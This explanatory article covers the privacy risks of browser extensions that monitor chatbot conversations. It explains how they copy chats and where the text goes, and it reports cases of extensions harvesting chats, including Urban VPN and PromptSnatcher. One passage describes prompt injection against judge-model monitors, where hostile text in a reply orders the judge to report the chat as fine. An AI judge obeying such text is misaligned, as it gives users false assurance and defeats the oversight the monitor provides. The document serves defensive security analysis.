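# Privacy and Security Risks of User-Installed AI Chat Monitors

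## What are user-installed AI monitors?

A user-installed AI monitor is software that people add to their own browser or device to read chatbot conversations and check, flag or report what it finds. It is usually a browser extension, a small third-party program that runs inside the browser and can read or change web pages. Some people want a warning when a chatbot flatters them or bluffs. Others want to keep client records out of a prompt, watch over a child, or help researchers who study how chatbots behave. A monitor has to see the conversation to do any of this, and many monitors send the text to another company, which adds another place where private text can leak.

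Safety Nudges is a Chrome extension from AI safety researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Its makers, Yadav, Wedgwood and Smith (2026), say on its Chrome Web Store page that it sends each turn of a ChatGPT or Claude conversation off the user's device to an external large language model. This model, called a judge model, checks the turn against a list of harms. If it finds a problem, a short notice appears in the chat window. Typical problems are flattery, overconfidence and anthropomorphization, which is a chatbot presenting itself as a person. Users can pause the notices at any time.

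Yadav and colleagues built it because, they argue, competition may push chatbot companies to promote products despite known risks, so users need oversight that those companies don't run. The premise has some support. 404 Media's May 2026 article *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* covers a study in which three researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, catalogued 37 design patterns that can lead chatbot users to act against their own interests. One of the three, Michal Luria, told the outlet that the incentives behind such patterns on social media have carried over to chatbots unchanged. A catalogue can show that these patterns exist, but not how often an ordinary user meets them or whether an outside monitor would catch them.

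Safety Nudges had only 74 users at the end of July 2026, by the store's count. It was still an alpha release, and its makers gave free access codes to people they had chosen. Anyone else had to supply a key for OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to other companies' models. OpenRouter tells customers that their prompts and responses "go through multiple touchpoints". A similar tool, Duke TRUST Lab's *Yesbot*, which scores replies for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), had one user in July. With so few users, the lack of recorded security incidents is very weak evidence that such tools are safe. Most of what is known about the risks comes from more widely used extensions with the same kind of access.

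### Monitoring by the chatbot's own provider

Chatbot companies monitor conversations too. In its *EU privacy policy*, OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its platforms to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes safety systems that evaluate each interaction, even for eligible business customers whose prompts the company does not keep. It also previews a system for risks that only show up across several interactions.

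Some of this monitoring is for the user's benefit. ChatGPT has optional parental controls, and parents who link their account to a teenager's will receive an alert if the teenager shows warning signs of self-harm, according to Consumer Reports. OpenAI also added pop-ups that suggest a break during long sessions. 404 Media reports that Center for Democracy & Technology researchers were unimpressed by these because the only options were "keep chatting" and "this was helpful".

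Monitoring by a provider doesn't expose the conversation to another company, because the provider already has it, but a user-installed monitor that relays text gives at least one other party a copy. In exchange, the user gets a monitor that they chose, can remove, and can sometimes use across rival products. For example, Suoja, an extension for families, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Character.AI. The two kinds of monitoring also tend to look for different things. OpenAI's policy mostly covers what users might do with the chatbot, while Safety Nudges looks for faults in what the chatbot tells the user. This division is loose, as the break reminders show. The company behind a commercial monitor also has its own incentives.

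### What people use monitors for

Safety Nudges belongs to the monitors that warn the user. Others collect evidence for researchers, stop data leaks at work or supervise children.

*Promptutor* (2026), a research tool from Carnegie Mellon University, collects users' conversations from ten chatbot platforms in the background once they opt in. According to its developers, it removes identifying details before sending the conversations to a research server. Users can turn collection off, view their data and request its deletion.

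How much volunteers learn before installing a monitor varies widely. Northeastern University's *Join the study*, the consent page for a joint project with the University of Pennsylvania, offers $10 to people who keep an extension installed for ten days while it copies the pages they visit on Google, ChatGPT and Gemini. It acknowledges a small risk that outsiders could see the data, and asks people not to install the extension on a shared computer, where it could pick up somebody else's conversations. By contrast, the Chrome Web Store page for the *Chatbot Data Donation Tool*, a research extension with a Stanford contact address and 16 users, describes it in a single sentence. Its volunteers may well get a full consent form elsewhere, but someone who finds the extension in the store does not.

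Nightfall sells a workplace monitor, an extension that checks for sensitive data employees try to submit to ChatGPT and shows them a notice. According to Nightfall, it can also send alerts to the employer's Slack, Teams, email or security system. The industry calls this data loss prevention.

The best-known monitor for children is probably Bark, from a US company that scans young people's messages for signs of trouble. Bark's *Gemini Monitoring for Families and Schools is Here* (2026) announced that the company's Chrome extension could now monitor what children type to Google's chatbot and alert parents or schools to concerns such as depression, self-harm or violence. Bark's store page showed 1,000,000 users in mid-May 2026, but the *Bark for Chrome* page on ExtScope, a site that tracks extension statistics, listed 600,000 by June 6. Both numbers cover everyone who has the extension, which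 also monitors social media and email, so they don't show how many children's chatbot conversations it reads.

Employers and parents often weigh the benefits and decide to install a monitor that reads the conversations of their employees or children, who bear much of the privacy risk.

### What leaves the device

Users can judge their exposure by how much of the conversation leaves the device, which may be nothing, only what they submit, or everything. The monitor's purpose is of little help in judging this.

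DSAIN Reliability Lens, from a research group at the University of Calgary's business school, is in the "nothing" class. It grades each chatbot reply from A to F by looking for patterns in the language, such as confident claims without a source or suspiciously exact statistics. DSAIN states that the extension runs entirely in the browser and transmits nothing. The whole package is about 16 kilobytes, far too small to contain a language model, which is consistent with a simple rule-based tool. This simplicity limits the depth of its analysis, and DSAIN says clearly that it does not check facts and measures only how a reply is put together. Contextia, a Firefox extension, looks for secrets in text before the user sends it to ChatGPT or Claude. Its developer similarly promises "zero network requests" and publishes the code so that others can check, but also warns that rules will miss things.

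A monitor can instead collect data only when the user submits it. The extension in *MonitrLLM* (2026) acts when the user clicks its icon and supplies a ChatGPT share link. The link gives the researchers the full transcript, not just the reply that bothered the user.

Safety Nudges and Promptutor are in the "everything" class, which covers every turn on the supported chatbot sites while the tool is on. That is much less than all of a person's browsing, but it may well include the most private part.

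One product can fall into two classes. ParentLens, another monitor for families, has an optional privacy mode that analyzes conversations in the browser without transmitting their text. The parent controls this setting, which determines whether the monitor sends a child's words off the computer.

The store's privacy labels, which are the publishers' own declarations, are not much help in telling the classes apart. The labels for Safety Nudges and Yesbot both list "website content", which is a category of data and does not show where the data is sent. Yadav and colleagues do disclose the external language model in their description. Duke TRUST Lab explains what Yesbot looks for but not where the scoring happens.

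### The parts of an extension

An extension is a package of ordinary web files, one of which, the manifest, is required. In *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025), who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, call the manifest the extension's blueprint. The browser processes the manifest first, and it specifies which scripts the extension will run, on which websites, and which browser features the extension may use.

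Two other parts, the content script and the service worker, perform most of a monitor's functions. The content script runs inside the web page. It can read and change what the page shows and pass information to the rest of the extension, as Google's *Content scripts* explains. The service worker runs in the background. It cannot access the page directly, according to Google's *Get started* guide, but it can control more of the browser and send data to outside servers. The two parts communicate by passing messages.

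*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes BITE, a research extension whose content scripts watch ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini pages for new prompts and replies. When one appears, the script copies the text from the part of the page that holds the messages, puts it in a structured record and passes the record to the extension's service worker. A monitor that relays conversations needs only one further step, in which the service worker sends the record to a server.

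Host permissions list the websites on which an extension may read and act, from a single chatbot's address to the entire web. A developer can also run a content script on a site by adding the site to the script's own list in the manifest. Google's *Declare permissions* notes that changes to either list may trigger a warning, and that permissions help limit the damage if malware compromises the extension. A compromised monitor that can read only chatgpt.com would not expose the user's bank website, although for many people the sensitive material is in the chats.

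When someone installs an extension, Chrome summarizes these permissions in a short prompt. According to *Declare permissions and warn users*, an older Google page, the wording for one site is "Read and change your data on" followed by the site's name, and the wording for every site is "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit". The prompt shows whether an extension can access one site or all of them, but not whether it sends data elsewhere. A monitor that grades replies locally and one that relays every turn to another company can therefore produce the same prompt.

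Developers can use the narrower "activeTab" permission, which gives an extension temporary access to the site the user is on and triggers no warning in Chrome. It suits a monitor that acts only on request, but one that checks every reply automatically needs ongoing access.

The code that a user agreed to install will not stay the same. By default, Chrome checks for new versions of an extension at startup and every few hours, according to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*, and installs them once the extension is idle, mainly when its service worker has stopped running. If a monitor stays active, an update may be delayed until the browser restarts. Companies that manage their employees' browsers can pin an extension to a version they trust, but Google describes no way for individuals to do this, only a button that makes updates arrive sooner.

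Chrome has one check on extension updates. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an update adds a permission that carries a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts it. This helps when an update to a note-taking extension requests access to every website. It helps much less with an AI monitor, which already has permission to read the user's conversations. A new version could use them quite differently without requesting a new permission.

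Chrome users receive extension updates through Google's Chrome Web Store, which Seetharam and colleagues estimate holds up to 180,000 extensions. Google requires developers to follow its policies and to put all of an extension's code in the package, so that reviewers can inspect it. The current rules, known as Manifest V3, forbid extensions from downloading and running code from elsewhere. Reviewers may see from the package that a monitor relays text, but they can't inspect the receiving server to see what the recipient does with it.

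### Where the danger comes from

The most obvious source of danger is the publisher, the person or company that controls the extension's store listing and updates. A publisher may intend to deceive from the start, or may begin honestly and later decide that the conversations are worth money. Conversation harvesting means collecting conversations for a purpose other than the service the user installed. Seetharam and colleagues examined 5,551 extensions with AI-related names or descriptions from the first nine months of 2025 and found 154 previously unreported malicious ones, just under 3%. That figure covers AI-themed extensions in general, so it can't be read as a rate for monitors.

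Someone can also take over an honest publisher's extension, either by getting into the developer's account or by buying the extension. Seetharam and colleagues cite The Great Suspender, a popular extension whose new owner added malicious code after buying it, and the compromise of an extension from the data-security company Cyberhaven. Takeovers appeal to attackers because automatic updates deliver the new code to existing users.

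Users have little information about who controls a monitor. An earlier copy of the Safety Nudges store page named Carnegie Mellon University as the developer, with its postal address, and listed the extension as offered by "james-wedgwood". By the end of July, the page listed it as offered by "safety-nudges", with the same version number. This was very probably a routine change by the same people, but a sale could look much the same to users.

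An attacker can try to manipulate a monitor without controlling the extension, by putting hostile text in the conversation. A chatbot's reply may quote a web page, an email or a document that a stranger wrote, and the monitor will read that text too. If it passes the text to a judge model, the stranger can try prompt injection, which means writing text that the model will follow as an instruction, such as an order to report that the conversation is fine. Google tells developers to guard against malicious pages by never running a page's text as code. Judge models have no such clean separation, because their instructions and the conversation both reach them as language. A rule-based monitor like DSAIN's has no model to instruct, but a reply that avoids the phrases it looks for could still earn a good grade.

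## How does a monitor read a conversation, and where does the text go?

A monitor can copy a conversation from the page on the user's screen, from the traffic between that page and the chatbot's server, or from a share link the user provides. *On the radar* (Nahorney, 2026), an article for the security company Expel, describes the first two as the ways malicious extensions collect chats. Honest developers can use both methods too, so users can infer little from the method alone about what a publisher wants with the text.

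### Reading the page

The browser keeps a structured copy of a web page, called the Document Object Model (DOM). A content script can search the DOM for the boxes that hold messages and copy the text inside. BITE, the research extension in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, works this way and captures only the part of the conversation currently loaded in the browser.

The method therefore misses some text. Messages further up a long chat may not load until the user scrolls to them, and a redesign of the chatbot's page can break the search altogether. BITE also reads email, but only in Gmail, because its developers would have had to map and test every other provider's page separately. Some of the eight participants also used chatbots in mobile apps, which the extension didn't cover. These gaps protect some of the user's privacy, but they also make the tool less able to catch the problems it is meant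 to catch.

This method needs ongoing access to the chat site. Google explains that developers can make this access optional and request it while the extension is running, so someone who uses only Claude doesn't have to grant access to ChatGPT as well. After granting access, the user will notice very little, because copying text doesn't change the page and the only visible signs of the monitor are those its developer chose to add.

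### Wrapping the browser's network functions

When someone submits a prompt, the chatbot's page typically sends it to the company's server and collects the reply using a function built into the browser, either fetch or the older XMLHttpRequest. An extension can "wrap" these functions, which means replacing them with versions that do the same job but also keep a copy of the data sent and received.

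An ordinary content script can't replace the page's own fetch function, because Chrome runs content scripts in an "isolated world", where they share the page's DOM but not its functions. Duo's *Message passing and security considerations in Chrome extensions* describes the usual workaround. The developer loads a second script into the page itself. That script can't use the extension's messaging system, so it sends the copied text to the content script through window.postMessage, a general browser function for passing messages. Chrome also lets developers run a content script directly in the page's "main" world. Such a script can start before any of the page's own scripts, so the fetch wrapper can be in place before the first message.

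Koi, a security company, found this method in Urban VPN, an extension that harvested conversations. The injected script received prompts and replies before the browser displayed them, along with timestamps, conversation identifiers and the name of the model. Every other request and response on the page also passed through the wrapper, so an extension built this way could copy material the user never opened, such as the titles of old chats, if the page downloaded it.

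An honest developer might still prefer wrapping, because it gives cleaner text and doesn't depend on the page's layout. But Google's sample code for receiving these messages checks that a message came from the same window and has the expected label, and another script on the page could pass both checks. A monitor that copied the sample could therefore judge text that the chatbot never wrote.

Wrapping fetch requires no more permission than reading the page. Chrome's install prompt is the same for both, and the chat looks normal afterwards. A skilled user could type "fetch" into the browser's console, where the original function appears as native code and a wrapped one usually shows the replacement code. But error-reporting tools on ordinary websites also wrap fetch, so this check would raise many false alarms.

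### Fetching a share link

The user can give the monitor a share link, as in MonitrLLM, and the monitor then gets the whole transcript. In principle, this needs no permission to read the chatbot's site, since the user could paste the link into a web form instead. It is also the easiest method to notice, because nothing happens until the user shares the link.

Anyone who has a share link can open the conversation. A leak of the monitor's list of links therefore also exposes the conversations, unless the users have since deleted the links.

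*Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that the websites of 15 chatbots share conversation links or chat identifiers with advertising, analytics or social media services. Most of these links probably open only for the account holder, but anyone could open one that was created to share the conversation. The study covers the chatbots' own websites, so it doesn't measure how well monitors protect links.

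### The relay, stop by stop

Some monitors never send conversation text anywhere. The makers of Nudge Lens, which gives chatbot replies a risk score, promise that it processes text only in the browser. Descriptions of other tools are harder to interpret. The BITE paper refers to "on-device inference" with a "locally deployed" Llama model, but also places that model "in the backend". The model has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each and about 35 even when heavily compressed. Few laptops could run it, so it more likely ran on the researchers' machine, in which case conversation text left the participants' devices.

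If a user asks ChatGPT, for example, whether to tell an employer about an epilepsy diagnosis, a monitor that relays the message creates extra copies of it. The chatbot's provider already has the message, and on some chatbots another company may have part of it. *Tracking Conversations* found three chatbots that share readable snippets of prompts and replies with Microsoft Clarity through session replay, a technique for playing back what visitors did on a site.

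The **content script** copies the message and passes it to the **service worker**. Both run on the user's computer. Chrome shuts down a service worker after a period of inactivity, so a monitor that needs earlier turns has to save them, most simply in the extension's storage on the same computer. Anyone with access to that computer might then find the message there, even if the user had deleted the chat.

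Seetharam and colleagues recorded the next step in Supersonic AI, an email assistant with 26 users that they classed as malicious. When the user pressed "Generate reply", the content script gathered the whole email thread and the service worker sent it, unredacted, to an outside server. Opening an email was enough to trigger a similar request for a summary, which in their test included a LinkedIn verification code. Supersonic AI doesn't monitor chats, but a monitor that relays every turn would move text along the same path. Seetharam and colleagues describe the handover between the two scripts as a common design pattern, so what matters is who receives the text and what they do with it.

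A monitor often sends the text to **its own server** first. The server's operator can read the message, log it with the user's IP address, and lose it in a breach. The Safety Nudges extension could contact OpenRouter directly for users who supply their own OpenRouter key. For users with a free access code, it probably sends the text through a server that the researchers control, because otherwise the extension would have to contain the researchers' key, which users could copy.

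On the store page, Yadav and colleagues declare that they don't sell users' data or transfer it for purposes unrelated to the extension's core functionality. This allows them to relay conversations, since that is the core functionality. They don't say there which judge model they use, who provides it, whether the extension sends earlier turns along with the newest one, or how long anyone keeps the text. They refer users to a separate privacy policy for details of data handling. Their suggested citation includes a GitHub address for the project, though source code can show only what the extension sends, not what the recipients keep.

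The **model-routing service** comes next. By default, OpenRouter does not store prompts or responses, and keeps only metadata such as their length and the response time. There are several exceptions:

- Customers can turn on logging, and an organization's administrators can then read everything its members send.
- Customers can let OpenRouter use their text to improve its product, in return for a 1% discount.
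- OpenRouter screens requests for child sexual abuse material and may keep what it flags for human review.
- For some models, which OpenRouter labels "Safety Retention endpoints", it or the provider may keep any request in order to prevent abuse. Customers can exclude these models in their privacy settings.

These settings belong to the account that pays for the request. Users who supply their own key can choose strict settings, but users with an access code depend on the settings of whoever issued it and have no obvious way to see them. Supplying a key also carries a risk, because the extension then holds the key and a thief could use it to run up charges.

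Finally, the message reaches the **judge model's provider**. OpenRouter's *Privacy Policy* (2025) disclaims control over what models do with customers' text, "including for use in their model training", and refers readers to each provider's terms. Those terms can be strict. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, some deployments keep the customer's content on infrastructure that the customer controls, and OpenAI doesn't train on business data unless the customer opts in. But the customer in such a deal would be the monitor's publisher or the routing service, not the person worried about epilepsy and work.

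The monitor's verdict then returns by the same route. It can be sensitive too, because a warning that someone is relying too heavily on a chatbot is new information about that person, and the companies along the route may be able to keep it.

### How much text a monitor relays

A judge model generally has no memory of earlier requests, so the monitor has to resend earlier turns for it to spot a pattern that builds up over a conversation, such as steadily growing flattery. This greatly increases the amount of text sent.

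Suppose a chat has 20 turns, each with a prompt and reply totaling 300 words. A monitor that sends only the newest turn each time relays 20 × 300 = 6,000 words. A monitor that resends the whole history each time sends one turn, then two, and so on up to 20. The total for n turns is n(n+1)/2, which here is 210 turns, or 63,000 words. A compromise is to send at most the last five turns each time.

| Each request contains | Words relayed in 20 turns | Words relayed in 40 turns |
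|---|---|---|
| Newest turn only | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Last five turns | 27,000 | 57,000 |
| Whole history | 63,000 | 246,000 |

The larger totals overstate the loss of privacy in one respect. The 20-turn chat contains only 6,000 words, not counting repeated text, and a recipient that keeps every request ends up with the same conversation either way.

Resending matters more when a recipient keeps only some requests. Suppose a company stores one request in a hundred at random during a 20-turn chat. If the monitor sends only new turns, the company has a 1% chance of storing the user's first message. If the monitor resends the full chat each turn, that message goes out 20 times and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A stored request would also contain 10.5 turns on average instead of one. A single flagged request or leaked log entry could hold nearly the whole chat.

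### Why encryption in transit does not help

Chatbot sites use HTTPS, which encrypts data between the browser and the server so that someone on the same Wi-Fi network can't read the chat. But a monitor works inside the browser, where the text has to be readable for the user to see it. A page-reading script copies the text after decryption. A wrapped fetch copies prompts before the browser encrypts them and replies after it decrypts them.

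A well-built monitor also encrypts the relay, and Google tells extension developers to communicate only over HTTPS. Encryption protects the conversation from outsiders in transit, but each company that receives it handles the text in readable form, so most of the risk in a relay comes from those companies. OpenRouter, for instance, screens even the traffic of customers who have asked for zero data retention, which it couldn't do if the text were unreadable to it. The judge model also needs readable text.

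It also makes the relay harder to check from outside. Nahorney advises companies to look for extensions whose permissions exceed their advertised function, and for browser processes that regularly connect to unknown domains. These checks are sensible for catching a VPN that reads chats, but a chat monitor that misused the text could pass both, because it is supposed to read chats and may well be supposed to contact a server.

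### What Manifest V3 does and does not limit

Manifest V3 bans remotely hosted code, which is any code the browser runs from outside the extension's own files, according to Chrome for Developers' *Deal with remote hosted code violations*. The rules also ban eval, a function that runs a string of text as code. The few exceptions include managers for scripts that users supply, and a debugging interface that shows a warning bar at the top of the window while in use.

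A monitor can obey all of these rules and still copy every word of a chat, because the copying code is included in its package and the user has given it access to the site. Google could hardly stop extensions from reading pages without also disabling translators, grammar checkers and the monitors themselves.

Manifest V3 phases out the blocking version of webRequest, a browser interface that let extensions intercept and change requests as they happened. Seetharam and colleagues note that this limits an extension's ability to read sensitive network data. The restriction doesn't affect a script that wraps fetch inside the page, because that script doesn't use webRequest.

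The rules also allow a monitor's behavior to change between updates. Chrome for Developers' *Improving security in Manifest V3* suggests two replacements for remote code. An extension can download a configuration file that turns its features on or off, or it can call a remote service, which developers can change without resubmitting the extension to the store. However, Chrome for Developers' *Troubleshooting Chrome Web Store violations* lists building an interpreter to run complex commands from a remote source as a violation, even if the commands arrive as data.

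An on/off switch is well within that limit. If a monitor's package contains code for sending either the newest turn or the whole history, its publisher could switch every user to sending the whole history by editing a configuration file. Changing the judge model or starting to keep the conversations could take only a change on the server.

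## Have publishers of such tools misused the conversations?

Yes, publishers have misused conversations on a large scale, although no known case involves a monitor from a research group. The closest case is Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension. Its publisher offered to check people's chatbot conversations for their protection but also copied those conversations, by its own account partly for marketing. Other publishers have hidden similar copying in AI sidebars, ad blockers and a tool for improving prompts. Some established companies also collect chats, and at least one says so in its terms.

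### Urban VPN's "AI protection"

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through another server to hide their address from the websites they visit. Urban VPN Proxy had about 6 million users on Chrome when Koi reported on it in December 2025. Its store listing also advertised "AI protection" that would check prompts for personal data such as an email address, check replies for unsafe links, and warn the user. That feature is an AI monitor, though most users presumably wanted the VPN.

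The Urban VPN extension began copying conversations on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI with version 5.5.0, which the publisher released on July 9, 2025. Koi found no chat-copying code in earlier versions. The extension wrapped the page's network functions and sent the text to two of Urban VPN's servers. Existing users received the new code through an automatic update.

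According to Koi, the extension kept copying conversations even when the user turned off its warnings or disconnected the VPN. The publisher had hardcoded the relevant settings, so users could stop the copying only by removing the extension. The extension could warn someone against giving ChatGPT their email address while sending that same address to Urban VPN.

The advertised checks didn't need all this text. An extension can find email addresses and phone numbers with simple rules in the browser, much as Contextia looks for secrets. Checking a link may require sending it to a server, but not the rest of the conversation.

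Koi found the same code in three other products from the publisher: 1ClickVPN Proxy, Urban Browser Guard and Urban Ad Blocker. All four products were in both the Chrome and Edge stores, and the eight listings had just over 8 million installs in total. Urban VPN Proxy accounted for about 7.3 million of those installs.

### Three descriptions of the same collection

Users could learn about the collection from the consent prompt during setup, the privacy policy or the store listing. Koi quotes all three. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) quotes more of the prompt, and The Hacker News quotes more of the policy.

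| Where users could look | What it covered | Stated purpose | Stated recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent prompt | "ChatAI communication", among other data | "To provide these protections" | None in the quoted wording, which refers to the privacy policy |
| Privacy policy, June 25, 2025 | Prompts and chatbot replies | Safe browsing and marketing analytics | BiScience, an affiliated data broker, and its business partners |
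| Chrome store listing | "Web history" and "Website content" | The extension's core functionality | No sale to third parties "outside of the approved use cases" |

Only the policy disclosed the marketing use. The policy was dated two weeks before version 5.5.0, which suggests that the publisher planned the commercial use from the start. A new user who read only the consent prompt would have learned that the extension processed chats, but would reasonably have thought this was for their protection. According to Koi, people who had installed the extension before July never saw the updated prompt.

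The publisher may still have counted users as having agreed to chat collection because they kept using the service. A 2024 copy of Urban VPN's *Privacy policy for Urban Free VPN proxy Unblocker* for a Firefox version treats continued use as consent to any later change in the policy. An Urban VPN policy for another Firefox add-on had the same clause in November 2025.

The policy is less clear about what BiScience receives. The publisher promises measures to filter out personal details but admits that it "cannot fully guarantee" their removal. The policy also classes chats as browsing data, and says BiScience uses raw browsing data to produce insights that it shares commercially. Koi's conclusion that Urban VPN sells the conversations to advertisers is a fair reading of the policy, but the technical evidence traces them only as far as Urban VPN's own servers.

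The Chrome Web Store listing for *Urban VPN Proxy* became less informative over time. In March 2024, the publisher stated in the description that it shared aggregated and anonymized browsing data with affiliates and business partners "for commercial use". By February 2026, the description mentioned only "security analysis" on the publisher's servers.

The "approved use cases" in the store declaration may help explain the AI protection feature. In January 2025, an anonymous researcher quoted by The Hacker News accused BiScience and its partners of building visible features that supposedly needed browsing history, to claim an exception in Google's data rules. If the accusation is right, a chat checker could similarly have given the publisher an acceptable reason to read chats, though nobody has shown that this was the motive.

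### What the stores and the publisher did

Google did not immediately respond to The Hacker News, and Microsoft said it was investigating. All four extensions were gone from the Chrome store by December 18, 2025, a day after Koi noticed that Google had removed their "Featured" badges, and from the Edge store by December 23. Koi's Idan Dardikman told The Hacker News that outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had removed the extensions or the publisher had withdrawn them.

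Urban VPN Proxy was back in the Chrome Web Store by February 2026, and its April listing shows a newer version, 5.12.4. The publisher had dropped the "AI protection" text but still declared that it didn't sell users' data outside the approved use cases. The listings can't show whether the new versions copy chats.

In spring 2026, Tom's Guide's *Urban VPN has released its own in-house protocol* reported that Urban VPN's privacy policy still covered AI prompts and replies. The company's website also had instructions for users who wanted it to "stop selling your data anonymously to 3rd parties". This is hard to reconcile with the store declaration, unless the publisher thinks its sales fall under an approved use case. Tom's Guide asked the company why it collected and sold data, but had received no reply by publication. Neither Koi nor The Hacker News reports a reply from the publisher.

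### Later cases

Secure Annex, another security company, calls the practice "prompt poaching". Four further cases became public between December 2025 and July 2026.

| Extension | What it offered | How it copied chats | Users | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI sidebars, December 2025 | Several chatbots beside any web page | Read messages from the page | About 900,000 | No longer in the Chrome store |
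| ChatGPT Ad Blocker, March 2026 | ChatGPT without ads | Copied the page's HTML | No count published | None |
| PromptSnatcher (two ad blockers), June 2026 | Ad blocking on any site | Wrapped network functions | About 90,000 | Researchers filed abuse reports |
| Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain, July 2026 | Better prompts | Wrapped network functions | About 100,000 | None |

The sidebars are the largest of these cases. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* found that their makers had copied a legitimate sidebar from the company AITOPIA and added code to collect ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations. The sidebars worked, so users had no obvious reason to suspect them. Every 30 minutes, the sidebars uploaded the chats and the addresses of all open Chrome tabs, which can reveal search terms and the names of internal company pages. Removing one sidebar opened the store page of the other.

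Both extensions asked for consent, but only to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". According to OX Security, they began copying conversations once the user agreed. One extension's privacy policy stated that all information stayed in the browser, while the other's disclosed that it collected saved chat history. OX Security reported both to Google on December 29, 2025, and heard the next day that the matter was under review. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* later noted that they were no longer in the Chrome Web Store.

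MalExt Sentry, which tracks malicious extensions, gave the name PromptSnatcher to an operation behind two ad blockers, Smart Adblocker and Adblock for Browser. OffSeq's *PromptSnatcher* reproduces the post announcing the finding. The two extensions shared a capture engine and a partner number, and they covered the same eight chatbots as Urban VPN. On five of the chatbots, they also checked whether the user had a paid subscription, which would be useful to someone studying the AI market.

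Cyber Security News' *PromptSnatcher Ad Blocker Extensions Steal AI Chats From ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) describes extensions that blocked ads using public filter lists but also collected users' AI chats. They could keep up to 10,000 characters of a prompt and 30,000 of a reply, and sent this text with a device identifier. The setup screens offered "Enhanced Protection" without mentioning chats. The Firefox versions were declared to collect no data, although they contained the same engine.

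The operator could also add chatbots to the list of targets without updating the extensions. Meta AI was missing from the list packaged with the extensions but present in the configuration file they downloaded, so someone who inspected only the package would have had an incomplete list of affected sites.

SecondBrain is probably the closest of the four to an AI monitor, because its users wanted help with their chats and expected it to read some of their prompts. Its publisher described it as "a transparent prompt optimizer", according to ChromeBoard's *Prompt Optimizer Secondbr*. *Chrome SecondBrain тайно похищает чаты ChatGPT и Copilot* (2026), from the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, reports that a researcher analysed the code and found that the extension copied every prompt and reply on nine platforms, even if the user never used the optimizer. One of the nine was Microsoft 365 Copilot,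 which companies use for internal work.

According to 24 Канал, a configuration file turned the consent settings on and the data protection settings off every time the extension started. SecondBrain encrypted the chats it sent, but the company issued the keys and could read everything. Its store declaration claimed that it collected no data. ThreatCluster's *Chrome Extension Steals AI Prompts from 100k Users Across Multiple Platforms* adds that the behavior appeared in a fresh browser profile without any action from the user. Both accounts are secondhand, so the evidence for this case is weaker than for the sidebars or Urban VPN.

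The evidence against ChatGPT Ad Blocker is weaker still. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) concludes that the extension's main purpose was to steal full conversations and post them to a private Discord channel, but the code it describes fits that conclusion poorly. The extension redacted any unbroken piece of text longer than 150 characters, which would remove most paragraphs of a typical reply, though short prompts and list items would get through. The process started from the panel that opens when someone clicks the extension's icon, and the Discord message was headed "New Ad Report Received".

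This could have been a careless tool for reporting ads the blocker had missed. But DomainTools found that the ad blocking was switched off, which is hard to explain in an honest ad blocker. Either way, a user's short messages could end up in a stranger's Discord channel.

Evidence from companies' own networks suggests that the practice goes beyond these named cases. Nahorney wrote in March 2026 that Expel had handled several dozen incidents in the previous month involving Chrome extensions that copied AI conversations. He doesn't say how many extensions were involved, so a few popular ones may account for many of the incidents.

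### Collection disclosed in the terms

Extensions from established companies collect chats too. The Hacker News reports that Secure Annex identified two. One, from the web-traffic measurement company Similarweb, has about 1 million users. The other, StayFocusd, helps users limit their time on distracting websites. It belongs to the market-data company Sensor Tower and has about 600,000 users. The Hacker News describes Similarweb's collection and how the company disclosed it, but gives no such details for StayFocusd.

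Similarweb reportedly added the ability to monitor chats in May 2025. It updated its privacy policy on December 30 to cover prompts, uploaded files and chatbot replies. Two days later, in a pop-up with the full terms, it told users that it collected their inputs to AI tools for its analysis of web traffic. Like Urban VPN, Similarweb warns that it can't guarantee the removal of all personal data.

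Similarweb's extension works much like tools that conceal their collection. It reads the page or wraps network functions, and downloads a configuration file with instructions for extracting text from each chatbot. The main difference is whether users have a fair chance to refuse.

Consent means little unless people know before the copying starts that a company will use their chats commercially, and have a practical way to refuse. The PromptSnatcher and SecondBrain users had neither. The sidebar users could refuse, but those who consented were agreeing to anonymous analytics. New users of Urban VPN could learn about the chat collection from the policy, but they couldn't decline it and still use the VPN. Malwarebytes puts that case in a gray area, where a publisher has "technically disclosed" the collection but few people would accept it if they understood it.

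The consent Similarweb has obtained since January 2026 is more meaningful, because users who read its pop-up learn that the company takes their chats, and they can then remove the extension. It is still far from ideal, because few people read full terms of service and the pop-up came months after the collection reportedly began. Chats may also contain details about friends or clients who haven't agreed to the collection.

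Consent is a harder problem for AI monitors than for VPNs or ad blockers, because monitors need to read chats. The wording in Urban VPN's prompt about processing chats to provide protection would accurately describe an honest monitor that relays text. To distinguish such a monitor from Urban VPN, users would need to know what else each publisher does with the conversations and how long it keeps them.

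Google has since tightened its rules so that, from August 1, 2026, extensions may collect only data that is "strictly necessary" to their disclosed single purpose (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). Publishers must also prominently disclose all collection and tell users about any changes to data practices after installation. A VPN that collects chats for marketing would break these rules even if the user had agreed to it. Similarweb might argue that measuring the use of AI tools is part of its purpose. The rules clearly allow a monitor's publisher to collect chats for checking, but not for advertising.

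### How good the evidence is

Most of the technical findings come from companies that benefit from alarm about extensions. Koi sells extension scanning and ends its report with an invitation to book a demo. Malwarebytes advertises its own VPN below its article about Urban VPN. These incentives could affect which cases the companies choose and how dramatically they describe them. The incentives are less of a reason to doubt the central claims, because anyone with the right version of an extension can unpack it and read the code. Koi published the identifiers of all eight listings, and MalExt Sentry's report includes a command that reproduces part of its findings.

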